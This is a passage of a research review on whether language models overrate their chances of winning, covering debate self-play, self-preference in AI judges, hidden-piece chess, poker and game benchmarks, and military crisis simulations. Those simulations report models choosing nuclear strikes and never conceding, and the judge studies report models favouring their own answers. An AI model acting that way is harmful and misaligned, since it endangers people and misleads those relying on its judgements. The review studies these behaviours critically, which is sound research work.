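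A more plausible cause is the speech the debater had just written. The instructions for the rebuttal asked for a passage on why its side would win, and those for the closing speech asked for a clear reason to vote for it. The debater then had to estimate its chances immediately after making its best case for winning. If models give the most weight to what they have just written, each round would push the estimate up. Prasad and Nguyen did not test this. An experimenter could do so by asking for the estimate in a separate call after both closing speeches, or by asking just before each speech as well as just after it. If the rise disappeared, it would have come mostly from the timing of the question. It would then matter a great deal for an agent that argues its case and acts in the same step, but less for one that pauses before deciding whether to fight.

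### Prompts that reduced the rise

Prasad and Nguyen tried three other ways to make the debaters more cautious, all in debates between copies of the same model. In the first, they prompted each debater to think through why it would win, but also why its opponent could. In the second, they used a published technique in which the model reasons about a problem from different points of view. In the third, they told each debater that its opponent was highly skilled, without revealing that the opponent was a copy.

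| Prompt | Opening bet | Closing bet | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 64.1% | 75.2% | 11.1 |
| Consider why the opponent could win | 67.0% | 70.1% | 3.1 |
| Reason from different points of view | 71.0% | 76.7% | 5.7 |
| Told the opponent is highly skilled | 63.9% | 70.6% | 6.7 |

All three reduced the rise, and considering the opponent's case reduced it most, but none came close to fixing the estimates. Even after considering why the opponent could win, debaters finished 20 points too high. Changing the point of view made the final estimate slightly worse than in ordinary self-play, and the rise was smaller only because the debaters started at 71%. Someone choosing a prompt for a real agent should therefore check how high the estimate is when the agent has to act, as well as how far it has moved.

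The third prompt also shows that the models made little use of information about their opponents. Average opening bets were almost identical whether the debaters believed they faced a copy of themselves or a highly skilled debater. Individual models did shift, with Gemma 3 27B dropping from 69% to 55% and DeepSeek's chat model rising from 55% to 63%. Some of this is noise, since each model made only twelve bets per condition, but describing the opponent did not reliably move estimates in the sensible direction.

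Telling debaters that their odds were 50% worked much better than any of these prompts. Unfortunately, that requires someone to know the odds already.

### How far the result reaches

The experiment cannot show which debaters deserved to win, because the model judges often disagreed and favoured the side opposing the motion. The panel had two copies each of QwQ-32B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek's chat model. It split three to three in 7 of the 60 debates, and those verdicts depended on adding up the judges' stated confidence. The verdicts are therefore too unreliable for a serious test of discrimination, such as whether a debater bet less in the debates it went on to lose.

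A longer version of the experiment also casts doubt on the opening figures. Prasad and Nguyen ran 28 debates with an extra round of rebuttals, using the five models that could keep to the required format. Opening bets averaged only 49.7%, and closing bets 58.6%. The researchers attributed the low start to the choice of models, but the same five had opened at an average of 73% against other models and 59% in ordinary self-play, so their selection does not explain it. Because bets rose again during the debates but the opening overestimate disappeared for no known reason, I trust the upward drift more than the 73% figure.

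All ten models date from early 2025 or before, and nobody appears to have published a replication with models from 2026. The closest recent evidence comes from studies in which groups of agents discuss a question to answer it together. These agents have no opponent, and their confidence is in their answers, so the studies test whether discussion makes agents overconfident, not whether they overrate their chances of winning.

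In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents' confidence rose by about 5.5 points during discussions that reached the right answer and 10.5 points during those that reached a wrong one. Groups with wrong answers finished at nearly 90% confidence. The comparison slightly exaggerates the problem, because the wrong groups started lower and had more room to rise. Even so, rising confidence was not a reliable sign that a discussion was heading toward the right answer.

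*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) reports a similar weakness when copies of the same model debate whether evidence supports a claim. Agents' confidence in the second round correlated at 0.69 with their confidence in the first, but at only 0.10 with whether they were correct. Discussion improved the confidence ratings slightly, raising their AUROC from 0.54 to 0.61. But answers given with at least 90% confidence were right only about 58% of the time, less often than those given with 60% to 70% confidence.

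Models that are free to change their answer sometimes do, even when they started out confident. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect. A model that kept its answer after criticism did not become less confident, but one that switched often became more confident in its opponent's answer than it had been in its own. In 577 cases, the first speaker was wrong with over 90% confidence and the debate corrected it. The researchers had instructed both models to be confident, which may explain why criticism had so little effect on those that kept their answers. In the policy debates, a debater could not switch sides, so it could express doubt only through its bet.

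### When a model judges its own answers

Some researchers have measured a model's view of its own chances without asking for a probability. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and explain their answers. They then showed each model one of its own answers alongside another model's and asked which was correct. They kept only pairs with exactly one correct answer, asked about each pair in both orders, and dropped verdicts that changed with the order.

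DeepSeek-V3 chose its own answer in 73% of these comparisons, but its answer was the correct one in only 66% of them. The other strong models also overrated themselves, while the weaker ones underrated themselves, often preferring a rival's explanation when their own answer was right. Random guessing would produce the opposite pattern, because it moves the share of comparisons in which a model picks its own answer closer to half. A model that usually wins would then underrate itself, and one that usually loses would overrate itself.

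The 73% is how often DeepSeek-V3 chose its own answer after seeing both. It never forecast how often it would win. The excess could also arise without favouritism. A model that misreads a passage will probably misread it again when it judges the answers, and so pick its own mistake. A judge that always stuck to its first reading would choose its own answer 100% of the time.

Mahbub and Feng separated this kind of agreement from a preference for the model's own style. When a model's own answer was wrong, the model was more likely to choose that answer if it could recognise it as its own (a correlation of 0.63). Replacing two words of the answer with synonyms made models worse at recognising it and better at choosing the correct rival. For Mistral Small, accuracy in these cases rose from 27% to 34%.

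The researchers then had each judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers would be in the judge's own style. The bias should have disappeared if style were its only cause, but it grew, apparently because the judge was left to choose the answer it agreed with. So part of the bias comes from recognising a familiar style, and part from the judge reaching the same conclusion when it judges as when it answered.

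### Overplacement: rating oneself against others

Another approach is to ask a model to compare itself with people. Xu and colleagues adapted the human tests of overplacement to their sets of ten exam questions. They asked each of three models how many questions it could answer, and how many an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person could. They also had the model answer the questions in each of these roles, and treated its accuracy in a role as that person's true score.

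Xu and colleagues' measure is the model's overestimate of the other person minus its overestimate of itself. They call a positive score overplacement, but it means that the model overrated the other person more than itself, which is underplacement in Moore and Healy's terms. All three models had positive scores for experts and negative scores for laymen. For a randomly chosen person, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B had clearly negative scores, while Claude 3 Sonnet's score was close to zero.

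GPT-4o's low estimate for the average person could well be accurate, so it doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4o overrates itself by comparison. The benchmark for that estimate is GPT-4o pretending to be an average person, which barely changed its accuracy. A real person picked at random would presumably do much worse than GPT-4o on expert-level chemistry. Still, an agent that judged opponents by labels such as "expert" and "layman", as these models did, could be too cautious against opponents with impressive titles and overconfident against everyone else.

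*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) used a game in which everyone picks a number and the closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If all players reason perfectly and expect the others to do so, they all choose zero, so a lower number suggests that a player expects cleverer opponents. Of 28 models, 21 chose lower numbers against other AI models than against humans. Twenty of those 21 chose even lower numbers on average when the opponents were described as AI models like themselves, although the median choice was the same for 13 of them.

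The model seems to rank its own kind highest. But the experiment did not test whether this ranking was wrong, and people do tend to choose numbers well above zero in this game. A model that rates its copies as especially clever should also predict a harder game against them, with no better than an even chance of winning.

### Liking one's own work and expecting to win

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments on self-preference in eight models. In the basic test, a model received a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and put one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, next to each. In its public chat interface, GPT-4o favoured GPT over Gemini 98% of the time. The preference disappeared when the model was used through the programming interface, where it had no standing instructions identifying it.

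That let the researchers change the model's identity. When they told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, it favoured GPT over Gemini in 94% of its answers. When they told it that it was Gemini, it favoured Gemini in more than 99%. Models also came to prefer an invented system called Kingo after being told that they were Kingo. The preference therefore depended on the name the model had been given, not on how good the named system was.

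The effect also appeared in more practical judgements, but it was weaker. Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate job candidates who had praised one of the two models, as well as security software and a medical chatbot built on one of them. The researchers estimated that the ratings favoured the option linked to the model's assigned identity 66% of the time. Many of the differences were less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Telling the models to be neutral hardly reduced the effect.

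None of this measures a win estimate, because a model might prefer its own answer and still correctly predict that a panel will choose its rival's. An experimenter could show the model both answers, ask which is better and which the panel will choose, and compare its prediction with the panel's verdict. The experimenter could also repeat the identity experiment with forecasts. If GPT-4o reads the same debate transcript and match record, and its forecast changes when it is told that it is Gemini, then self-preference is distorting its win estimates.

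Self-preference could matter in contests between different models, particularly once an agent has seen its opponent's work and has to judge who is ahead. It is a poor explanation for the overconfidence in self-play debates, where the average opening bet was 14 points too high. Both debaters had the same name and style, so a preference for either gave a model no reason to expect to win, and neither had read any of the other's speeches when it placed its opening bet.

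## Measuring in games with known answers

The rules of chess and poker determine who wins, so an experimenter can score win estimates without relying on anyone's opinion. Debates need judges to pick a winner, and the judges in Prasad and Nguyen's experiment often disagreed. In games with hidden cards or secret roles, the software records the hidden facts, so the experimenter can check whether a player's beliefs about its opponent were correct. The experimenter can also stop a game at any point and have copies of the players finish it a hundred times to estimate the odds from that position.

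Almost nobody has used these advantages to study win estimates. Tournaments between models record who won but not what the players expected. Most studies that do measure beliefs measure narrower ones, such as where a player thinks a hidden piece is. These studies are still relevant because a player who misreads the opponent's cards, or misunderstands which side the rules favour, will misjudge its chances even if it judges its own skill accurately.

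### Certainty about a hidden piece

*Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) uses Regent Chess, the variant with a secret royal piece called the Regent, to test what models believe about their opponents. Each player's king starts as the Regent. From their fourth turn, players can secretly make any other piece they own the Regent, and they can do so again 15 moves later. Capturing the opponent's Regent wins the game.

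On every turn, the model returned a move and a list of squares where the opponent's Regent might be. It gave each square a probability and assigned the remaining probability to all the other pieces combined. The software logged every transfer, so after the game Joshi could compare these probabilities with the Regent's actual location.

The main result is that, across 80 games, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had given more than a 50% chance of being the Regent, and only one was. Capturing the Regent wins the game immediately, so a model with accurate estimates should win on at least half of such captures. Flash-Lite won on 0 of 22 in the first batch of games and 1 of 40 in a repeat.

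| Model | Correct captures at over 50% confidence | Share correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 | 2% | 0% to 9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 | 14% | 4% to 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 of 24 | 29% | 15% to 49% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with four times the output limit | 4 of 10 | 40% | 17% to 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 8 | 50% | 22% to 79% |

The samples for the other models are too small to rank them. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro's 4 out of 8 is hard to interpret, because it would be about right if the model had claimed 50% or 60% each time but much too low if it had claimed 90%.

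Joshi points out that captures are a skewed sample, because a piece that is easy to take is less likely to be the opponent's hidden Regent. That explains why few captures found the Regent, but the model could see which pieces were exposed and should have lowered its probability that each was the Regent.

Better reasoning might not have found the Regent either. Joshi tried several predictors, including a hand-built tracker with full access to the game's internal state. Once secret transfers were possible, none of them reliably beat a uniform guess, which gives each of the opponent's remaining pieces the same probability. The opponent was a fixed program that timed its transfers almost at random, so a sensible player would have given many pieces a small probability each. On captures, the uniform guess had a Brier score of 0.020, while Flash-Lite's was 0.145. The model was far too sure of something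 it had little way of knowing, which Moore and Healy call overprecision.

The result may not apply widely. All the games were against that one program, which did not react to what the model believed. Joshi also notes that a general benchmark of stated confidence had ranked Flash-Lite the worst calibrated of fifteen models. Each model gave its belief and its move in the same response, and asking for both together may have made the beliefs less accurate. Joshi's other Regent Chess study, described earlier, found smaller errors when it used separate calls.

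Missing answers are another problem, and would also affect a test of win estimates. Flash-Lite gave a usable move and belief on 86% of its first 25 turns but on only 48% of the next 25. If a model tends to give no usable answer when the position confuses it, the remaining answers will make it look better than it is.

These probabilities estimate where the Regent is, not who will win, and a player can be wrong about one and right about the other. In one game, Flash-Lite put 70% on one square, 20% on another and nothing on a third. It then captured the piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons. That piece was the Regent, so the model won.

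That game was less unusual than it sounds. Of the 91 captures Joshi checked, only 24 took a piece on a square that Flash-Lite had listed, about as many as chance would produce. Flash-Lite's stated beliefs therefore did not guide its captures.

Asking for beliefs separately can produce inconsistent answers. Karpov's *MafiaScope* (2026) is a tool for Mafia, a game in which players try to work out each other's secret roles. After every public statement, it questions a copy of the player, so the answer never enters the game. According to Joshi, repeating the question at the same frozen moment changed the answer 34.8% of the time.

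### From evidence to belief to move

A model might play badly because its beliefs are wrong or because it doesn't act on them. To separate these causes, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, in three games. In one, two players repeatedly choose between actions A and B, and the model has to infer the fixed probability with which its opponent picks each. Another was a simplified three-player poker game in which each player holds one card from a deck of 20. The last was The Chameleon, in which players give one-word clues about a secret word and try to catch the one player who doesn't know it.

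The researchers measured the model's beliefs by asking it directly and by training a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts the hidden fact from the language model's internal activity just before it acts. The probe was more accurate in four of five comparisons.

That comparison slightly favours the probe, which was trained on many games with the correct answers attached, whereas the model simply had to reply. To check how much the probe was computing itself, Sobotka and colleagues trained a similar predictor on only the information in the prompt. This predictor came close to the probe at predicting how often the opponent played each action. On harder inferences, such as which of two types of opponent the model faced, it did little better than chance. So the models had apparently inferred things that they failed to report.

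Their beliefs also became less responsive as a game went on. Early revisions broadly followed Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. But the correlation between the models' internal revisions and the correct ones fell below half its starting value by round 10 of the repeated game and by turn 3 of the other two games. Llama's revisions in the repeated game also became too small. An agent with this weakness would tend to keep its opening win estimate after its position had worsened.

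*Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* reports a different error in poker. Across 1,084 beliefs, Llama 3.1 70B's revisions were three to six times too large and almost unrelated to the strength of the evidence (a correlation of about 0.06). The model also gave a 17% probability that the opponent held a "trash" hand, when a calculation that accounted for the players' strategy gave 66%. A player who thinks the opponent rarely holds a bad hand should underrate its own chance of winning, so wrong beliefs about an opponent don't always lead to overconfidence.

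In Sobotka and colleagues' experiments, much of the loss came after the model had formed its belief about the opponent. Suppose action A scores 2 points if the opponent plays A and 8 if the opponent plays B, while action B scores 6 and 3 respectively. A player who thinks the opponent plays A 70% of the time should expect 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.8 points from A and 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.1 from B, so should choose B. The model would have scored more in about 95% of repeated games if it had chosen the action with the higher expected score under the beliefs that the probe recovered.

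Llama's own choices closed only 34% of the gap between random and optimal play. Acting on its decoded beliefs would have closed 96% of the remaining gap. The pattern was the same for the beliefs that the models stated. The shortfall came partly from a trivial bias towards whichever action was labelled "A". Adding the decoded belief to the prompt changed how the models played but did not reliably raise their payoffs.

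The prompt for the repeated game asked for only a single letter, so the models had little room to do the arithmetic. A newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, largely closed the gap between belief and action when there were two actions, but the gap reopened with three. An agent deciding whether to fight might therefore estimate its chances of winning accurately and still make the wrong choice.

### Misjudging the game or overrating oneself

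A beginner at tic-tac-toe may think that whoever moves first should win, although the game is a draw if both sides play well. If she moves first, she will overestimate her chances because she misjudges the game, even if she doesn't overrate herself. To tell these two errors apart in a model, an experimenter needs to know how well the model judges a game when it isn't playing.

In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict the outcomes of 121 two-player board games. Most were new variants of tic-tac-toe, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. More than 450 people also judged games they had not yet played. For 78 of the games, the researchers could estimate the result of perfect play. They scored a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

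| Predictor | Average error | Predictions within 0.5 of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-search program | 0.06 | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 0.15 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.22 | 84% |
| o3 | 0.27 | 83% |
| People | 0.32 | 69% |
| GPT-4, answering directly | 0.42 | 60% |
| Program that simulates random moves | 0.43 | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, answering directly | 0.51 | 47% |

The scale runs from −1 to 1, so halving an error converts it into an error in expected score. GPT-5 was off by about 7.5 percentage points, people by 16, and GPT-4 by 21. By 2025, the best models could judge a simple unfamiliar game better than people who were equally new to it. If GPT-5 overestimated its chances in such games by 20 points, misunderstanding the rules would probably not be the main reason.

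These errors have no direction, so they don't show whether models favoured one side. Perfect play is also the wrong benchmark for players who make mistakes. Two weak players might each win half their games even if the first player could force a win. The right comparison for a model's win estimates is how often it wins from each side when it plays a copy of itself.

An experiment could combine the two judgements by asking a model to predict a game between two copies of itself, then telling it that it is one of the players and asking again. Nothing relevant has changed, so the estimates should match. A higher estimate the second time would show that the model overrates itself, and any error common to both estimates would show that it misjudges the game. The same method would work in chess. *ChessQA* (2025) already has models judge a position from White's side by choosing the closest of five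 evaluations, so an experimenter would only have to add a version in which the model is playing White.

### What playing models have estimated

No published study appears to have asked a model for its chance of winning during a chess or poker match and then scored a large set of answers against the results. The closest is *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026), in which seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, played 1,000 hands of poker at the same table.

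When a model mentioned its equity in its private reasoning, Singla and colleagues compared the claim with a computer estimate. Equity is the average share of the pot that a hand would win if betting stopped and the dealer dealt the remaining cards. The researchers also converted words into numbers, counting "strong" as 70% and "weak" as 30%. But they recorded only the size of each error, then combined it with measures of whether the model identified its hand correctly and used certain poker vocabulary. The resulting score cannot show whether a model overrated its hands. Anyone with the logs could find out by recording whether each estimate was too high or too low.

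Equity also leaves out folding. A player with 20% equity who bluffs well may win the hand much more often than that, because the others fold. To measure players' estimates of winning, the experimenter would have to ask them for their chance of taking the pot. In a seven-player tournament, accurate estimates of finishing first would average about 14% across the players.

A study described in Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* recorded whether models overestimated or underestimated themselves, but in a game without an opponent. Models tried to identify 20 sketches, much as in Pictionary. Gemini expected to get about 10 right and got fewer than 1 on average. Afterwards, it estimated that it had got 14. These overestimates of its own score are weak evidence of how Gemini would judge its chances against an opponent who might be just as bad at the game.

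### Benchmarks from tournaments

Large tournaments can supply the true odds that such studies lack. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes one held on the platform of the same name, which is run by Kaggle, Google's data-science site. Each pair of models played 40 games of chess or 20,000 hands of poker. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

The chess ratings ranged from 1325 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0 for DeepSeek V3.2. GPT-5.2 was rated 933, which gives it an expected score under the Elo formula of about 9% against Gemini 3 Pro, 39% against o3, 72% against Grok 4 and 98% against Claude Opus 4.5. Opponents this varied would let an experimenter test discrimination, which self-play cannot measure. The ratings are a useful supplement to head-to-head results, because a 40-game match has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points when the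 score is near 50%.

In poker, the experimenter must define winning, because a model can lose more chips overall than an opponent and still win most of their matches. GPT-5 mini had the worst overall result, losing 95 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per 100 hands, while Gemini 3 Pro lost only 15. Yet GPT-5 mini won 65% of the matches between them. Anyone predicting the winner from overall losses would have picked the wrong model, because those losses depend on the size of each win and loss and on the other opponents. GPT-5.2, which won the most chips overall, beat its opponents in 57% to 76% of matches.

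Success in one game also predicted success in another poorly. Gemini 3 Pro came first in chess but eighth of ten in poker, so an agent that judged its poker chances by its chess record would have been badly overconfident.

Even a model playing against itself may not have a 50% chance of winning in every role. In Game Arena's version of Werewolf, two werewolves play against a village team of six. When Gemini 3 Pro controlled all eight players, the village won 73% of games under the standard rules and 57% under rules adjusted for balance. Under the adjusted rules, the correct estimate would be 57% for a villager and 43% for a werewolf.

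To benchmark estimates during a chess game, researchers can use the Stockfish engine, which measures an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. *LLM CHESS* (2025) converts this number into a chance of winning with a formula from Lichess, a chess website. In simplified form, for an advantage of c centipawns, it is

Win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c)).

Being a pawn ahead gives about a 59% chance, and three pawns about 75%. But the engine formula doesn't account for who is playing, so in a level opening position it gives both sides 50% even when one is much stronger. If GPT-5.2 put its expected score against Gemini 3 Pro at 40% in such a position, the estimate would look 10 points too pessimistic by the engine formula but about 31 points too optimistic by the tournament ratings.

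The engine's evaluation also doesn't account for forfeits over illegal moves, a common way for language models to lose. In Game Arena, a model forfeits the game if it fails four times in a row to produce a legal move. Weaker models such as DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 often needed more than ten retries in a single game, so they could lose from good positions. Stockfish is better for testing whether a model lowers its estimate when its position gets worse, while final results are a better check on whether the estimate is right.

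Researchers could begin with games that models have already played, since Game Arena publishes complete records. A chess player in Game Arena receives the current position and the full list of moves on every turn. An experimenter can therefore give a fresh copy of the model the information the player had at move 20, ask for its chance of winning, and compare hundreds of answers with the recorded results. The prompt should also name the opponent, because the position and moves don't show whether it is Gemini 3 Pro or DeepSeek V3.2. The experimenter must use the same model that played the game, because a stronger one might have won from positions where the original player lost.

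## Reading the evidence from crisis and war simulations

In crisis simulations, language models play national leaders choosing between diplomacy, threats and force, and they often choose force. An inflated win estimate would explain this, since a side that overrates its chances demands too much and ends up fighting. But a model may also choose force because it estimates that it is losing, because its instructions call for force, or because nothing real is at stake.

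To tell these apart, researchers need to know what the players expected. So far they have mostly recorded how far the players escalated and, in one study, how well they forecast their opponents' moves. Researchers did not ask the players in either of the two best-known simulations how likely they were to win.

### Escalation without win estimates

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) put eight copies of one model in a simulation, each in charge of a fictional nation. Some nations wanted to change the world order and others wanted to keep it. On each of 14 simulated days, each agent wrote up to 250 words of private reasoning and then picked from 27 actions, which ranged from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. GPT-3.5 described the consequences. The researchers ran ten simulations with each of five models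 in each of three scenarios, which began with no conflict, an invasion or a cyberattack.

Each action received a severity score: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for routine business, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear escalation. A nation's escalation score for the day was the sum of its actions' scores. For example, two acts of posturing and one non-violent escalation add up to 20, about what GPT-3.5 averaged when there was no initial conflict.

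| Model (no initial conflict) | Average escalation score | Violent actions | Nuclear actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4, base version | 19.1 | 5.7% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 0.03% | 0% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 4.4 | 2.6% | 0.2% |

The base version of GPT-4 lacked the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. Every model's score was higher at the end than at the start in every scenario, though most of the increases were not statistically significant. GPT-3.5's rose from 10 to 26 in the scenario without an initial conflict. All the models also built up their armed forces, although they could have disarmed. The score depends on how many actions an agent takes as well as how violent they are. A larger share of Llama 2 Chat's actions were violent than GPT-3.5's, but it took fewer actions and had the lowest score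 in the table.

The agents returned only their reasoning and their actions. Nobody asked them to estimate their chances of winning, and the simulation had no winner to check an estimate against. Anyone who cites the study as evidence of overconfidence is inferring a belief from an action, and the agents' reasoning shows how unreliable that inference is. GPT-3.5, leading a nation called Red, launched an all-out nuclear strike on its rival Purple, which had just acquired nuclear weapons, to remove that threat and make Red the dominant power in the area. It presumably expected the attack to work. But the base version of GPT-4 justified a nuclear strike with "We have it! Let's use it", which implies no view of the odds.

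*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a two-move wargame between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The remaining differences depended on the model, and some models were more aggressive than the experts. Aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers had a model write out a discussion between the players or just list their team's actions, which has no effect on the balance of forces. The different choices don't show that models and experts had different expectations of winning, because the experts could have been just as hopeful of winning a war but more afraid of having one.

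### A tournament with forecasts

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) came closer to measuring beliefs. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had better technology and more warheads, and State Beta had the larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns.

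In each turn, both players moved simultaneously. Each player first reflected on the situation, judged how credible its opponent was, and rated its own ability to forecast the opponent's moves. It then forecast the opponent's next action with high, medium or low confidence. Finally, it publicly signaled what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the signal. The software passed the text of each stage to the next, so the player had to make its forecast before choosing its action.

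Players chose from 30 options described in words. Payne gave each option a number that the players could not see: −95 for complete surrender, 0 for a return to pre-crisis positions, 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. The side that chose the more escalatory option gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two numbers. A lead of five points won the game outright. Otherwise, the side with more territory at the end won. Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit, and 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

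| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average forecast error | Average of actual minus forecast | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 85 points | −6 | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 97 points | +43 | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 149 points | −55 | 8% |

The win counts leave out self-play. GPT-5.2 went from losing every game to winning three-quarters of them, but the sample is small. If deadlines made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur by chance about 6% of the time. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

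The 95% figure that made headlines refers to two different results. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) uses it for nuclear threats, while *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* (Jacobs) uses it for games in which at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. Payne reports that each side at least signalled a nuclear threat in 95% of games, and that at least one side used a nuclear weapon in 95%. One use was enough for a game to count toward the second figure, however long the game lasted. Out of about 650 choices, players chose nuclear use 28 times before the last turn of a game. Even if every player had also chosen it on the last turn of every game, nuclear use would make up only about 11% of choices.

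### What the forecasts can and cannot show

The forecast errors are hard to interpret because the rungs of the ladder are unevenly spaced. A player that expects a formal protest (3) and gets a border incursion (50) is off by 47 points, close enough for Payne to count the forecast as exact. A player that expects a nuclear test (250) and gets a threat against its cities (850) is off by 600. A few large errors in nuclear crises can therefore account for much of a model's average error.

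The models also faced different opponents under different conditions. Gemini had a deadline in 10 of its 14 games, and Claude in 6 of 14. Claude's open-ended games included three against GPT-5.2, which rarely went beyond conventional war in such games and was presumably easy to forecast. A fairer test would compare each model's forecasts with those of a simple rule, such as predicting that the opponent will repeat its last action.

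Simulated accidents may also have distorted the bias figures. When a player chose a nuclear-level action, the software sometimes raised it by one to three rungs. This happened 46 times, and only the affected player knew. Accidents never lowered an action, so if Payne scored forecasts against the final actions, the accidents made every model look more prone to underestimating its opponents, by roughly 10 points on average. That could account for part of GPT-5.2's 43 points. The software made these changes at random, although Jacobs describes them as cases in which models chose actions more extreme than their own reasoning supported.

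Payne also reports an "optimism bias" of 135 to 179 points for the three models. This is the average error when a model expected less aggression than it faced. Any forecaster who ever underestimates aggression has a positive score, even one who is too pessimistic overall, as Gemini was.

The self-ratings could have tested overconfidence directly. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), a post about the study, Payne says he wanted to see how well his AI leaders judged each other and themselves. Each player rated its forecasting ability every turn, and the simulation recorded how accurate its forecasts were, but Payne published no comparison of the two. Instead, he quotes from the self-assessments. GPT-5.2 wrote that it could judge its uncertainty but had not turned this into better predictions. Claude wrote that its intellectual approach "may create overconfidence in managing nuclear dynamics",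 and threatened the opponent's cities on the same turn. It may have ignored its own warning or thought the risk worth taking. These quotations cannot show whether a model rated itself higher when its forecasts were better.

A player can predict each move correctly and still be wrong about who will win, so even a perfect record of such forecasts is not an estimate of the player's chance of winning.

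The direction of the errors is evidence against the idea that models escalated because they underestimated their opponents. If that were the reason, GPT-5.2 should have been the most aggressive and Gemini the least. But in open-ended games, GPT-5.2's actions averaged only 78 points, compared with 183 for Gemini and 187 for Claude. Restraint may have looked safe to GPT-5.2 because it predicted restraint from its opponents. The comparison is rough because Payne attributes the same bias figures to the open-ended games in one passage and to the whole tournament in another.

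Aggression and overconfidence can also occur separately in the results. Claude escalated readily in open-ended games and won all six against its rivals. If it had put its chances at 90% before each game, its record would not show that this was too high. GPT-5.2, the most peaceful player, lost all four of its open-ended games, so even a 50% estimate from it might have been the most inflated.

### Why nobody conceded

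Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from symbolic gestures to complete surrender. Players never chose any of them, even when they were close to defeat. The mildest option they chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which they took 45 times. Payne finds the lack of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming. He suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than capitulation, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

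The rules offer a simpler explanation. A player that made a concession could expect to lose territory, and one that surrendered lost the game. Suppose a player thinks it has a 5% chance of winning if it fights on. Surrender would reduce that chance to zero, so a player that cares only about winning should refuse to surrender, however bad the odds.

The two sides in Fearon's model can divide the prize, but Payne's game had one winner and gave no credit for a compromise. One scenario stated that there was "no partial victory". Casualties did not count against the winner, although fighting wore down both sides' forces. A player that took the described horrors of nuclear war seriously might still have chosen to back down. But the briefings also described backing down as a disaster, in one case because allies would defect to the other side.

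GPT-5.2's game against itself shows that a model can refuse to concede without being very aggressive or hopeful. Neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. One side slowly lost territory throughout, but it neither escalated enough to recover it nor offered terms.

### When a leading side misread restraint

The clearest misjudgement in the tournament came in a game between Claude and GPT-5.2 over a disputed territory, with a deadline of 12 turns. On turn 11, Claude led by 3.98 points and was close to outright victory. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, and Claude took this as a sign that "their resolve may be cracking". Claude predicted that GPT-5.2 would conduct a nuclear test. Instead, GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won outright, a swing of about nine points.

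Claude had used GPT-5.2's past restraint to predict its next move. That is sensible when many turns remain, because an opponent that holds back now can still escalate later. Here the deadline was close, and GPT-5.2 would lose if it kept holding back. Claude wrote that desperation might override its opponent's constraints, but its forecast was still 600 points too low.

This kind of mistake would tend to inflate a leading side's win estimate, but the game does not show that Claude's was too high. Claude called its position "commanding but dangerous", which could mean a 60% chance of winning or a 95% chance. If it meant 85% and was right, it would still lose about one such game in seven. Comebacks were also fairly common, with eight in 21 games by one count in Payne's appendix and twelve by another. Measuring Claude's actual chances would require replaying the game many times from turn 11.

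### Other explanations for escalation

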